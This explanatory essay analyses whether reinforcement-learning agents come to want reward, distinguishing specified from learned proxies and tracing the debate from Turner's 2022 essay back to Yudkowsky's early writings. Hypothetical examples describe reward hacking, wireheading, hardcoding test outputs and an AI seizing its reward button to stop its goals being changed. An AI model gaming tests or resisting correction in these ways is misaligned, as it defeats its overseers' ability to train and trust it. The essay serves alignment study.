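# Did AI risk proponents always hold that trained agents do not maximize reward? Three claims that get confused

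## Reward, learned goals and proxies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a training procedure scores the result, and the procedure then changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether such a system ends up wanting the score, or reward. In July 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, published *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay arguing that in general it does not, and that many of his colleagues had assumed it would. Some of them answered that they had known this for years. In the comments, Turner wrote that few people had absorbed the essay's points, and that some of those who called them obvious had not. Evan Hubinger replied that most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction by then,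 and pointed to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he had co-written. His co-author Chris van Merwijk wrote that the essay's basic point was already in that paper. The dispute matters because if well-known arguments for AI risk assumed that systems would seek reward, they need to be rebuilt or dropped, whereas Turner's point does not affect arguments that never assumed it. Turner thinks well-known arguments did assume it, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he worried that unsound arguments of this kind were influencing policy proposals in Washington.

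### Reward, policy and training

Turner's essay describes an AI that learns to put trash in a trash can while a human presses a button each time it succeeds. Most of what follows uses this example. The AI could be a robot in a yard, with a neural network connecting its camera to its arm. The network takes in camera images and outputs a probability for each thing the robot could do next. This mapping from what the system observes to what it does is the *policy*. The policy depends on the network's parameters, a large collection of numbers, and training consists of changing those numbers.

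*Reward* is the number the training procedure uses to decide how to change the agent. Pressing a button might earn +1, for example. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes that a human judge usually gives positive rewards for desirable actions and negative rewards for undesirable ones. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode.

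The robot does not need to perceive the reward. The +1 goes to the training procedure, which is separate software, and the robot's camera may never record the trainer pressing the button. In ordinary English, a reward is something pleasant that one receives, and Turner blamed the word for much of the confusion. He proposed replacing it with "cognition-updater", but that term has not come into common use.

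### What the policy gradient formula does

Methods that train a policy directly, by adjusting its parameters, are often called policy gradient methods, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) names REINFORCE as one of the earliest. After an episode REINFORCE makes this change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, τ for the episode, and R(τ) for the return. The learning rate, α, is a small number that keeps each change modest. The expression π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, in the situation it was in. As Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* explains, ∇_θ in front of the logarithm gives the direction in which moving the parameters raises the log-probability of that action fastest.

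The sum gives the direction of the step, roughly "more of what the robot just did", and the return sets how far to go. A large positive return produces a long step, a return of zero produces none, and a negative return produces a step backwards, which makes the same actions less likely. In practice the procedure averages over many episodes. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* likewise describes training as making actions more probable if they tend to raise the return and less probable if they tend to lower it.

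In a simplified example of one update, the trash robot comes across a wrapper and can either bin it or roll past. The network has a score for each option, and the softmax, the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities, converts them. Both scores start at zero, so each option has a 50% chance. The robot bins the wrapper, the trainer presses the button, and the return is 1. The gradient is +0.5 for the binning score and −0.5 for the other. With a learning rate of 1, which is far larger than would be used in practice, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the chance that the robot bins the next wrapper rises to about 73%. A return of 2 would have raised it to about 88%, a return of −1 would have cut it to about 27%, and a return of 0 would have left it at 50%.

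Reward enters the formula only once, as a multiplier on a step whose direction comes from what the robot saw and did. In a later essay, Turner calls reward a tool for controlling the strength of parameter updates. Current algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) multiply by the *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than expected, so a robot that already bins every wrapper learns almost nothing from binning one more. The formula contains no instruction to represent, predict or want reward.

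The update contains no instruction against wanting reward either. Suppose the robot had reached for the wrapper because part of its network was already computing that this would get the button pressed. The update would still make binning more likely, and it might well strengthen that part of the network.

Turner at first overstated what the formula guarantees. The original version of his essay said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he corrected this, saying that it is not true in general. Reward, he wrote, makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, through internal changes that depend on the network. In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with an explicit model of the environment. If programmers write a search for maximum reward into an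 agent's code, the agent maximizes reward by construction. Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent of that kind, but doubts that reinforcement learning will produce anything like it.

Textbooks still define reinforcement learning as learning to "maximize a numerical reward signal", in the words of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard introduction. This is a fair description of the training procedure, which is designed to increase expected return, but it does not follow that the resulting policy is trying to get reward. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher who commented on the essay, suggested distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's and no longer referring to "the agent's" target, which could mean either. He also disliked Turner's title because it implies that there is only one target.

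### What the trash robot might want

Here, a robot "wants" something if it reliably steers towards that thing, including in situations where other candidate goals would lead it elsewhere. Such situations hardly arise in the training yard. The robot bins trash and the button goes down, so an observer cannot tell which of several goals the robot has.

One candidate is the reward itself. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. One could test the robot by leaving the button within its reach. A reward optimizer that understood what the button did would press it and leave the trash where it was. That would be *wireheading*, which means seizing or altering the source of one's own reward instead of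 doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

However, an AI that takes control of the button does not necessarily want reward. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out that an AI with quite different goals might take control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change those goals. The AI's later behavior would help distinguish the two cases, since a reward optimizer would keep pressing the button and Pope's AI would have no reason to.

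The robot might simply want the trash in the can. It would then keep putting trash there after the trainers have left and no reward is coming. The trainers hoped for this outcome, and the formula is as compatible with it as with the reward optimizer.

It might also want something that coincided with binning during training. Suppose the can was the only red object in the yard. Every rewarded episode would have ended with trash both in the can and in a red container, so training on reward could not favour one goal over the other. Turner makes the same point with an example in which only one object is red and reaching it earns reward, so selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects.

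This happens because, in the formula's basic form, the return multiplies every action in the episode, relevant or not. If the robot swerved around a bench on its way to the can, the swerve is reinforced as much as the binning. Over thousands of episodes, the effect of the swerve mostly cancels out, because the robot succeeds about as often when it goes straight, and those successes reinforce going straight just as much. The effect of redness doesn't cancel out, because redness is present at every success.

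A change of scene separates these goals. The table assumes that the robot understands where its reward comes from.

| What the robot wants | The button is within reach | The trainers have gone home | A grey can stands beside a red mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Presses the button | Ignores the trash | Uses whichever one earns reward |
| Trash in the can | Has no use for the button as such | Bins the trash | Uses the can |
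| Trash in red containers | Has no use for the button as such | Carries the trash to something red | Uses the mailbox |

*Specification gaming* has no row because it is a kind of behaviour, not a goal. It means scoring well by an unintended solution. Suppose the trainers replace the button with a sensor on the lid of the can, which gives +1 for every item that drops through. The robot drops a wrapper in, takes it out and drops it in again, over and over. A robot that wanted reward would do this, but so would one that had come to like dropping things through the lid and had never computed anything about reward. Given the choice, the second robot would carry on after somebody unplugged the sensor.

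People commonly call specification gaming "reward hacking", but they also use that name for tampering with the reward mechanism. A report that a system "hacks its reward" therefore does not establish whether the system tampered with the reward mechanism or what goal the system has.

### Specified and learned proxies

The lid-sensor and red-can examples go wrong in different places. In the sensor example, the trainers wanted a clean yard but wrote a reward that counts items through the lid. That count is a *specified proxy*, a stand-in for what people want that is written into the reward or the objective itself. A policy that pursued exactly what this reward measures would still disappoint the trainers, because the mistake is in the reward they wrote.

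Even with a flawless reward, one that counts only litter that leaves the ground and stays in the can, the robot may learn to seek red containers if the only can in the training yard is red. This is a *learned proxy*, a goal that differs from the reward but that the agent acquires because it coincided with reward in training.

Specified and learned proxies need different fixes. Trainers can spot a specified proxy during training if returns climb while the yard stays dirty, and they can then rewrite the reward. A learned proxy may not show up at all, because the robot that seeks red containers scores perfectly. Rewording the reward won't expose it while the yard stays the same, since seeking red containers and the intended goal earn identical returns there. The trainers would have to vary the yard, for instance by repainting the can, which requires them to suspect that colour matters.

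A robot can have both problems if trainers reward it through the lid sensor and it also learns to pursue red. A reward optimizer has no learned proxy in this sense, because its goal is the reward itself, whether or not the trainers specified the reward well.

### Language models have read about reward before they receive any

Unlike the robot in this example, which starts from a blank network, current language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A pretrained model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline for a gambling law and the weekday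 on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

Lambert divides that further training into three kinds. In instruction tuning, the model imitates examples of questions with good answers. Preference tuning, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people comparing answers. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and use its scores as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest kind, covers tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

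The terms used for the trash robot also apply to language models. The policy is the language model, its situation is the text so far, and its actions are the pieces of text it adds. When only the complete answer is scored, the basic formula raises or lowers the probability of all its steps together, including reasoning that had nothing to do with the result.

This work routinely uses specified proxies. Lambert calls the reward signal in preference tuning "at best a proxy objective", because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, and he warns against training too hard on it. Tests for code are also a proxy. A model can pass them and get the reward by hardcoding the expected outputs instead of writing the program that should produce them.

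A blank network like the robot's has no idea of reward, so it cannot start out believing that binning trash brings reward. A pretrained language model, by contrast, was trained on explanations of reinforcement learning and plenty of speculation about machines that crave reward. It may therefore sometimes produce reasoning about how a grader will score its answer, even before it receives any reward. When such reasoning accompanies a high return, the formula can make it more common. Turner and critics such as Paul Christiano disagree about several things, including whether this amounts to wanting reward. Turner's 2022 essay mentioned the language-model case only to say that he had not yet tried to analyse it.

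## Three claims about what trained agents want, and how they relate

People who argue about what AI risk proponents already knew often confuse three claims about trained agents. The *non-reward claim* is that agents trained by reward need not value reward. The *proxy claim* is that trained agents acquire goals that merely correlated with reward and that nobody can predict. The *benign-shaping claim* is that, because reward reinforces chosen behaviour, it produces values that are partly the ones the trainers wanted.

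Someone who is very worried about AI and someone who isn't can both accept the non-reward claim. They are more likely to disagree about the other two. The "always held" claim is that AI risk proponents knew all along that trained agents do not pursue reward. It is about what people believed, so its truth depends partly on which claim about agents is being attributed to them.

### Three strengths of the non-reward claim

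The weakest form of the non-reward claim is that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes a trained agent want reward, so anyone who expects it to want reward needs an argument. A reviewer of *Reward is not the optimization target* thought this was the point Turner got right. The reviewer wrote that some people believe reward is the agent's target "by definition or by design", when this needs to be argued for. The reviewer had some sympathy for the objections that Turner went too far and that reward-seeking deserves attention as a hypothesis, but did not think either refuted the basic point.

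A stronger form of the claim is that training will not produce a reward optimizer unless there is a particular reason to expect one. Turner made this claim in 2022 when he wrote that wireheading was never a likely problem for trained agents without a specific story about why training would reinforce thoughts of getting reward. On this view, anyone who predicts reward-seeking has to supply that story.

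The strongest form is a prediction that the systems people actually train will not primarily pursue reward. Turner did expect generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward. In December 2025 he said a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system that made a reward optimizer's choices more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The system would have to have become this way through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximize reward.

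If the prediction is true, the definitional form is also true, because if wanting reward were part of the definition of a trained agent, every trained agent would want it. The reverse doesn't hold, since most trained agents might want reward even if the definition doesn't require it. The default form and the prediction can also each be true without the other. If developers deliberately trained systems to chase reward, the prediction would be false, but the default form could still be true. Or training might normally produce reward-seeking, which would make the default form false, but the prediction could still be true if developers noticed the reward-seeking and trained it away.

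By December 2025, Turner thought reward optimization was more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously. He also wrote that even if it did arise, that would not make reward the agent's target by definition, and that he should have made this point separately in the original essay.

The title *Reward is not the optimization target* has no qualifier, so a reader could take it as any of the three claims. One commenter wanted Turner to soften "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily try". A 2023 response gave a still narrower version, that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. Its author found this version more obviously true but less interesting.

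### What follows from what

The proxy claim implies the non-reward claim when "proxy" means a learned proxy, because an agent whose goals merely correlated with reward does not have reward itself as its goal. People also use "proxy" for specified proxies, and then the implication fails.

*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) of an essay by Turner, divides a common plan for making AI safe into three steps. Developers capture what they want in a loss function, a number that training is meant to lower, much as reinforcement learning is meant to raise reward. They train the AI on it, and then they get the AI to care only about optimizing that objective. Turner argues that every step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Specified proxies arise when developers write down the objective,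 and learned proxies arise when the AI comes to care about something else.

Suppose the trainers use the lid sensor, and the trash robot ends up wanting exactly the reward the sensor gives. The robot is then both pursuing a proxy for a clean yard and optimizing for reward. Someone who had warned that AIs would "pursue a proxy for what we want" would have been right about this robot without doubting that trained agents seek reward.

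A learned proxy can be what the trainers hoped for, as with the robot that simply wants trash in the can. Its goal is still a learned proxy because it coincided with the trainers' button presses but differs from them.

The non-reward claim doesn't imply the proxy claim. A trained network might have habits but no goals, and some people doubt that current systems have values in any sense. A language model might have goals that came from pretraining rather than from reward. Or the agent's goal might have correlated with reward but still be easy to predict, as it would be if trainers knew that their can was the only red object in the yard and had seen earlier robots chase red things.

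It also does not imply the benign-shaping claim. A robot that stuffs trash into a neighbour's red mailbox is not pursuing reward, but it still harms the neighbour.

The benign-shaping claim is only that the agent's values are *partly* the intended ones, so it is compatible with some desire for reward. One commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that after a few rewarded successes, an agent might want to complete the task, want reward, or want both to different extents, and that it is difficult to predict which.

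### When the proxy and benign-shaping claims conflict

A strong form of the proxy claim is that the agent's goals will have so little to do with what the trainers wanted that a capable agent pursuing them would almost certainly do great harm. A strong form of the benign-shaping claim is that sensible rewards reliably produce values close enough to the intended ones that a capable agent is safe. The two claims cannot both be true of the same agent.

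Weaker forms of benign shaping and the proxy claim can both be true. A robot could want litter off the ground, as its trainers intended, and also like red containers, which nobody foresaw. So showing that trained agents have some unforeseen goals does not refute benign shaping, and finding some good values in a trained agent does not refute the proxy claim. How dangerous the robot is depends on things neither claim covers, such as which goal it follows when the two conflict and how much it can do.

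Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "unpredictable". Imagine that the trainers produce a thousand robots, each starting from different random parameters. One collects bottles before wrappers, another works around the yard clockwise, and a third keeps checking that the lid is shut. Nobody could have said beforehand which robot would do what. But suppose all thousand clean the yard and leave the neighbours alone, and the trainers had good reason to expect this. Then the robots' goals were predictably benign, even though their details were unpredictable.

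The reverse can also happen. The trainers may know exactly what a robot wants, namely trash in red containers, but have no idea whether this will do harm, because they don't know what red things it will find where it works.

An argument from "nobody can predict what the agent will want" to "it will probably be dangerous" therefore needs another premise, that most of the goals the agent might plausibly acquire are harmful. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from uncertainty about which goals the agent will acquire.

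### What ruling out reward-seeking changes

The following numbers are only an illustration and do not estimate anything. Suppose that a future AI will turn out in exactly one of three ways: it seeks reward, it has a harmful proxy goal, or its goals are benign. A pessimist and an optimist each give the first possibility a probability of 0.5 but divide the rest differently. Then both become convinced that the AI will not seek reward. If they learn nothing else, each of them divides the remaining probabilities by 0.5 so that they add up to 1 again:

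$$P(\text{harmful proxy} \mid \text{no reward-seeking}) = \frac{P(\text{harmful proxy})}{1 - P(\text{reward-seeking})}$$

| | Seeks reward | Harmful proxy goal | Benign goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pessimist, after | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Optimist, before | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Optimist, after | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The pessimist still thinks harm is likely and the optimist now thinks it unlikely, although both accepted the same argument. If reward-seeking would also have been harmful, the pessimist's total probability of harm has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 and the optimist's from 0.55 to 0.1. This is good news for both, but how good depends on how likely harmful proxies are compared with benign goals, which the argument didn't address. The pessimist still puts that ratio at three to two.

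An actual argument against reward-seeking might also shift the ratio of benign goals to harmful proxies. Suppose it is that reward strengthens whatever the robot was paying attention to, and that the robot was mostly paying attention to trash. This is also a reason to expect a benign robot. If the pessimist thinks such evidence is twice as likely when the robot's goals are benign as when it has a harmful proxy, the probability of benign goals rises to about 0.57 instead of 0.4. The extra 0.17 comes from the evidence for benign shaping, not from the fact that the robot won't seek reward.

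A third person never believed in reward-seeking and has always assigned a probability of 0.6 to a harmful proxy and 0.4 to benign goals. This person hears Turner's argument and rightly changes nothing. The pessimist should become less worried after hearing it, and ends up with the same probabilities as the third person. Nobody could tell from their present beliefs which of them had changed their mind, and either might sincerely say "I think the danger is from proxies". One would have to read what they wrote earlier to find out who had relied on reward-seeking.

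Earlier writings need careful reading as well, because evidence that an author held one claim does not always show that the author held another. An author who wrote that trained agents end up with goals that differ from their reward was committed to the non-reward claim, at least for those agents. An author who wrote that AIs would pursue a poor stand-in for human wishes may have meant a specified proxy, and may have expected the AI to maximize reward. Writing that an agent need not want reward shows only that the author held the weak, definitional form, not what the author thought about benign shaping.

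Even a clear statement may not show that the author reasoned accordingly. One commenter on Turner's essay reported often having to explain to people that reward may not be the agent's target. The commenter thought these people understood the point but had not applied it to some other parts of their thinking about alignment.

### Equivocation

Some of the mistakes described above are equivocations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, an argument equivocates when it relies on an ambiguous term whose meaning changes from one use to the next. Its example is that the end of life is death, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness. "End" first means the point at which life stops, and then its purpose.

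An argument for the "always held" claim can go wrong in the same way:

- AI risk proponents have warned for years that AIs would pursue proxies.
- An AI that pursues a proxy is not pursuing reward.
- So AI risk proponents have held for years that AIs would not pursue reward.

The first line is true if the old warnings were about specified proxies, but the second is true only of learned proxies. A reader who doesn't notice that the meaning of "proxies" has changed will think the conclusion follows.

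Critics of Turner can equivocate on "reward hacking" if they treat specification gaming as proof that a system wants reward.

None of this has to be intentional. The encyclopedia's working definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it is, and an argument can seem that way even to the person making it. Turner has admitted that he drafted a post conceding some of his predictions about reward hacking before he remembered that his essay had not been about specification gaming.

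### Motte and bailey

In other cases, the words keep their meanings, but people switch between claims. The philosopher Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this pattern after a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, safe but dark and damp. The bailey is the poorly protected land around it, where people want to live. Defenders retreat to the motte under heavy attack and return to the bailey when the attackers give up. In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, the bailey is a claim that its proponents like but can't easily defend, and the motte is a safer claim that interests them less.

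A bailey in the AI debate might be that training by reward will produce an AI that seizes control of its reward and disposes of anyone who could interfere. The motte might be that nobody knows how to ensure that a trained AI wants what its developers intended. Shackel's description fits someone who argues for the bailey, retreats to the motte when a critic brings up the non-reward claim, and later returns to the bailey. It also fits an optimist who argues that AIs will have roughly the values that people reward because reward is not by definition an AI's goal, and who defends only the point about definition when challenged.

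Returning to the idea on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, Shackel objected that people often call this doctrine a fallacy, when a fallacy is an argument and a doctrine is a body of propositions. The fallacy comes when someone uses the doctrine to argue "Motte, therefore Bailey", offering reasons for the safe claim as if they supported the ambitious one. He added that moving between the two claims doesn't generally involve giving words new meanings, but it can. For example, "Morality is socially constructed" sounds radical until the speaker explains that "morality" means people's beliefs about right and wrong.

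Shackel coined the term with dishonesty in mind, but the pattern can appear without it. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, an essay on recent AI risk debates, draws on an earlier account of "hedge drift", in which a claim loses its author's caveats as others repeat it. For example, "a trained agent might come to seek reward" could become "trained agents seek reward". The author could then truthfully deny having made the stronger claim, even though it was the one readers had heard.

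A group can also produce this pattern without any member changing position. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes an online discussion in which three people argue for a bold claim, four argue for a modest one, and several more defend slight variations. To an opponent, the group seems to switch between the bold claim and the modest one.

Shackel took a stricter view, that people who declare their adherence to the same doctrine are open to criticism even if some put forward the bailey while others defend the motte. Whether that applies here depends on whether AI risk proponents share a doctrine. They share the conclusion that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they reach it in different ways. Someone who has only argued from learned proxies doesn't have to answer for a colleague's argument from reward-seeking, unless they also rely on it.

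Critics can make a corresponding mistake by attacking a "weak man", a view really held by someone who is an unusually poor representative of the other side. A straw man, by contrast, is a distorted version of an opponent's view. In Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, Scott Alexander credits a friend with noticing that motte-and-bailey is the mirror image of the weak man. A critic attacks a weak man by treating one careless blog post about reward-craving machines as the case for AI risk.

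### What "proponents always held this" could mean

Even after someone has picked one of the three claims and fixed its strength, "proponents always held it" can mean many things.

It is unclear who the proponents are. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes two hypothetical groups. One has always made a sensible claim, while the other makes a crazy claim but falls back on the sensible one when challenged. A member of the first group says "we have always held the sensible view" and has links to prove it. An opponent calls this a motte-and-bailey, produces links from the second group, and is also right. A review of *mob and bailey* recommends talking to specific people, since members of any large group may legitimately disagree. For a historical claim, this means naming authors. One good example is enough to show that some researchers held a view, but showing that the field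 held it would require a survey of the main texts or of the people in the field.

A claim that AI risk proponents "always" understood this should specify a starting date. When Hubinger told Turner in 2022 that most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction, he added that many of them used to get it wrong. His claim was about 2022, but a reader who remembers only that "they already knew" may assume it was also true a decade earlier. A 2019 paper can show that its authors understood something before Turner's essay, but not what anyone meant in 2014.

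The claim may also be true of some systems and false of others. AIXI maximizes reward by construction. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* put Monte Carlo tree search in the same category. This method plans by trying out possible sequences of moves and favouring those that score well. The commenter expected future AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which uses neural networks to guide such a search. An author who wrote that "the agent maximizes reward" may have been describing such a planner, and could consistently deny it of a policy trained with REINFORCE. Applying the sentence to every system trained by reward, however, would be the mistake that Turner described.

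Finally, "held" could mean that people stated the claim, that what they wrote implied it, or that they understood it privately. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* later clarified that he was claiming only that its authors understood the point and that large parts of the paper made no sense without it, not that the paper had communicated it well. A reader can check a statement by finding the passage, but checking an implication requires reconstructing the argument and seeing whether it fails without the claim. For a private understanding, the only evidence may be the person's later recollection, and a clear explanation can make people feel that they had known something all along.

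## The case that AI risk proponents never relied on reward-seeking

Defenders of the "always held" claim can cite writings that go back to 2001, two decades before Turner's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the early ones while at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he argued that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The later ones apply similar ideas directly to neural networks.

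Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* distinguishes two senses of its title, which give a standard for judging AI risk proponents' arguments. The first is that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. The second is that a reward function isn't a kind of utility function, because a utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas reward changes the agent. An author could have recognized the first point without recognizing the second.

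### A designed AI that does not chase pleasure (2001)

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes how programmers might build an AI that benefits people. The AI has a few ultimate goals, called supergoals, and adopts other goals only because it expects them to serve the supergoals. It applies reinforcement to itself. In one example, an AI that wants to cross a room trips over a banana peel, works out which of its own rules of thumb distracted it, and gives those rules less weight. Its goal throughout is to cross the room, and the negative feedback is only a means to that goal.

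Yudkowsky was partly answering people who held that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure. A subtler version of their objection held that the code that registers success must become more important to the system than success itself. Yudkowsky called this the "wirehead fallacy" and gave three replies. First, noticing success can be an ordinary thought, with no separate pleasure mechanism. Second, if an AI did replace its goals with a counter of goals achieved, by the same logic it should replace the counter with the belief that the counter is high, and it is hard to see where this would stop. Third, an AI judges a possible future by the goals it has now. If the trash robot imagined its success counter breaking and racing upwards while litter piled up, it would foresee a dirty yard and react, in Yudkowsky's words, with "Uh oh", not "Oh boy!"

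He also considered an AI that chooses its actions to get pulses of positive feedback. He denied that AIs would work this way and said they would "make choices to maximize anticipated supergoal fulfillment". Taken alone, this is the non-reward claim in its strongest form, as a prediction, and he made it 21 years before Turner made his.

However, Yudkowsky's reasons don't transfer to today's systems. He thought that humans chase anticipated pleasure because of "the way our neurally-based minds organize around positive feedback". In his own AI, feedback should not be able to change the supergoals or wipe out whole systems of thought, as he believed it could in a neural network. Modern AI systems are neural networks that developers train with this kind of feedback, so his contrast would group the trash robot with humans.

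Yudkowsky also didn't rule out wireheading. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. In 1983 Lenat reported that one rule had climbed almost to the maximum rating of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually moved some of the code out of the rules' reach. Yudkowsky expected a moderately mature AI to recognize this kind of change as bad. But he also described an AI that sounds a lot like a reward optimizer. He warned that if events or signals could adjust an AI's supergoals, a careless design would leave the AI pursuing those signals, and the system would "simply short out".

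The passage closest to modern training is about breeding AIs. In its example, programmers copy an AI many times, make random changes to the copies and keep whichever ones play chess best. Yudkowsky thought the resulting AI would want to win at chess, although discussions of this idea often assumed it would want to survive and reproduce. He expected it to have an instinct to protect its pawns but not its own memory. He reasoned that a copy could reproduce only by winning, so a separate desire to reproduce would not improve its play, and random mutation would reduce its goals to the simplest one that worked.

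If reproduction counts as the reward here, Yudkowsky was describing a system that wants the task and not the reward, but if winning does, he was predicting an AI that wants exactly what the test measures. He also came close to the proxy claim when he wrote that such a process might produce a superintelligence with enough computing power, but that it would probably not be friendly, and "I don't know what it would be". All these remarks were about a method he advised against.

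### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces (2006)

Yudkowsky's next opponent, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, did want to train an AI by reinforcement. In 2001, Hibbard suggested that simple machines could first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their "innate emotional values", so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behavior. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

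In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario was contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the problem affects supervised learning and reinforcement in general. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, the trainers' frowns are too few to outweigh the smiley faces. He also wrote there that he no longer supported the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, though he added a few days later that some of its criticisms of other methods still held.

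In a second email six days later, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished telling things apart from classifying them. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a human face, because the pixels differ. The important question is which one the AI counts as a smile, and the pixels don't determine that.

By then Hibbard preferred a two-layer design, in which people's agreement would reinforce the AI's idea of happiness, and happiness as the AI then understood it would reinforce everything else it did. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, and now imagined molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" at the AI. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that humans overwhelmingly agree that a molecular smiley face isn't a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify as people do if it was reinforced for agreeing with them.

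They disagreed about what would reinforce the AI, but both assumed that the AI would pursue it. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as separating an AI's motives, which the reinforcement supplies, from its means of achieving them. The loudspeakers make sense only if the AI wants the sound of agreement. Hibbard also gave evolution as an example of reinforcement learning, in which survival and reproduction reinforce mutations. Neither of them asked in these emails whether animals want to spread their genes, though the comparison raises that question.

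Although the happiness detector is itself a trained network, the smiley faces are a specified proxy in the terms used here, not a learned one, because the detector supplies the reward. Suppose the trash robot's trainers replaced their button with a camera system trained to recognize clean yards, but the system had learned to recognize green ones instead. A robot that painted the litter green would be pursuing its reward perfectly.

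### The evolution analogy (2007)

In November 2007 Yudkowsky did take up the question of what animals want. His essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as executing adaptations, not as maximizing fitness. (Fitness here means, roughly, success at passing on one's genes.) His main example is the taste for sugar and fat, and the argument goes like this:

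1. Fifty thousand years ago, calories were scarce. People who liked sugar and fat ate more of them, survived more often and left more descendants.
2. Their children inherited the liking, so it spread.
3. At no stage did anyone have to want descendants, or know that genes exist.
4. Food then became plentiful. The liking remained, and people now eat ice cream, which contains more sugar and fat than anything their ancestors could find.
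5. So a process that selects only for fitness can produce creatures that want something else.

A small calculation shows why the third step holds. Suppose a share *p* of a population likes sugar and passes the liking on to all its children. If sugar-lovers have on average *w*ₛ children each and everyone else has *w*ₒ, their share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{p\,w_s}{p\,w_s + (1-p)\,w_o}$$

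If half of a population loves sugar and averages 2.2 children, while the other half averages 2, the sugar-lovers' share rises to about 52% after one generation and 87% after twenty. People's desires affect this result only through how many children they have. Suppose some people care only about their descendants and eat sugar for that reason. They also average at most 2.2 children, so selection can't favour them over people who simply like the taste. If they sometimes misjudge what is good for their descendants, they average fewer.

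The desire for sex works the same way. Our ancestors who wanted sex had children, even if they didn't want children. A reader of the essay asked whether this explained the popularity of birth control, which lets people have sex without the children that the desire evolved to produce.

Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Evolution has no quick way to correct the cookie-eater. Tooby and Cosmides, quoted on the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, explain that natural selection can't tailor an individual's behaviour to its situation. It can only change which tendencies later generations inherit.

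When the analogy is applied to AI, training corresponds to natural selection, reward to fitness, and the policy to the animal. Training keeps whatever produced reward, and a liking for trash in the can, or for red containers, will produce as much reward as a liking for reward itself. Training then leaves the policy with a learned proxy.

One example is enough to refute the idea that selecting for something always produces a mind that wants it. This supports the weak form of the non-reward claim, but it doesn't show how often the mismatch occurs or whether training resembles evolution closely enough for the analogy to hold, which critics dispute. Yudkowsky's description of a taste bud as a sensor "connected to reinforcement circuitry" complicates the comparison, because reward could correspond either to fitness or to the signals that reinforce behaviour inside the brain. People don't want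 fitness, but a person who craves sweetness starts to look like a reward-seeker if reward means those signals.

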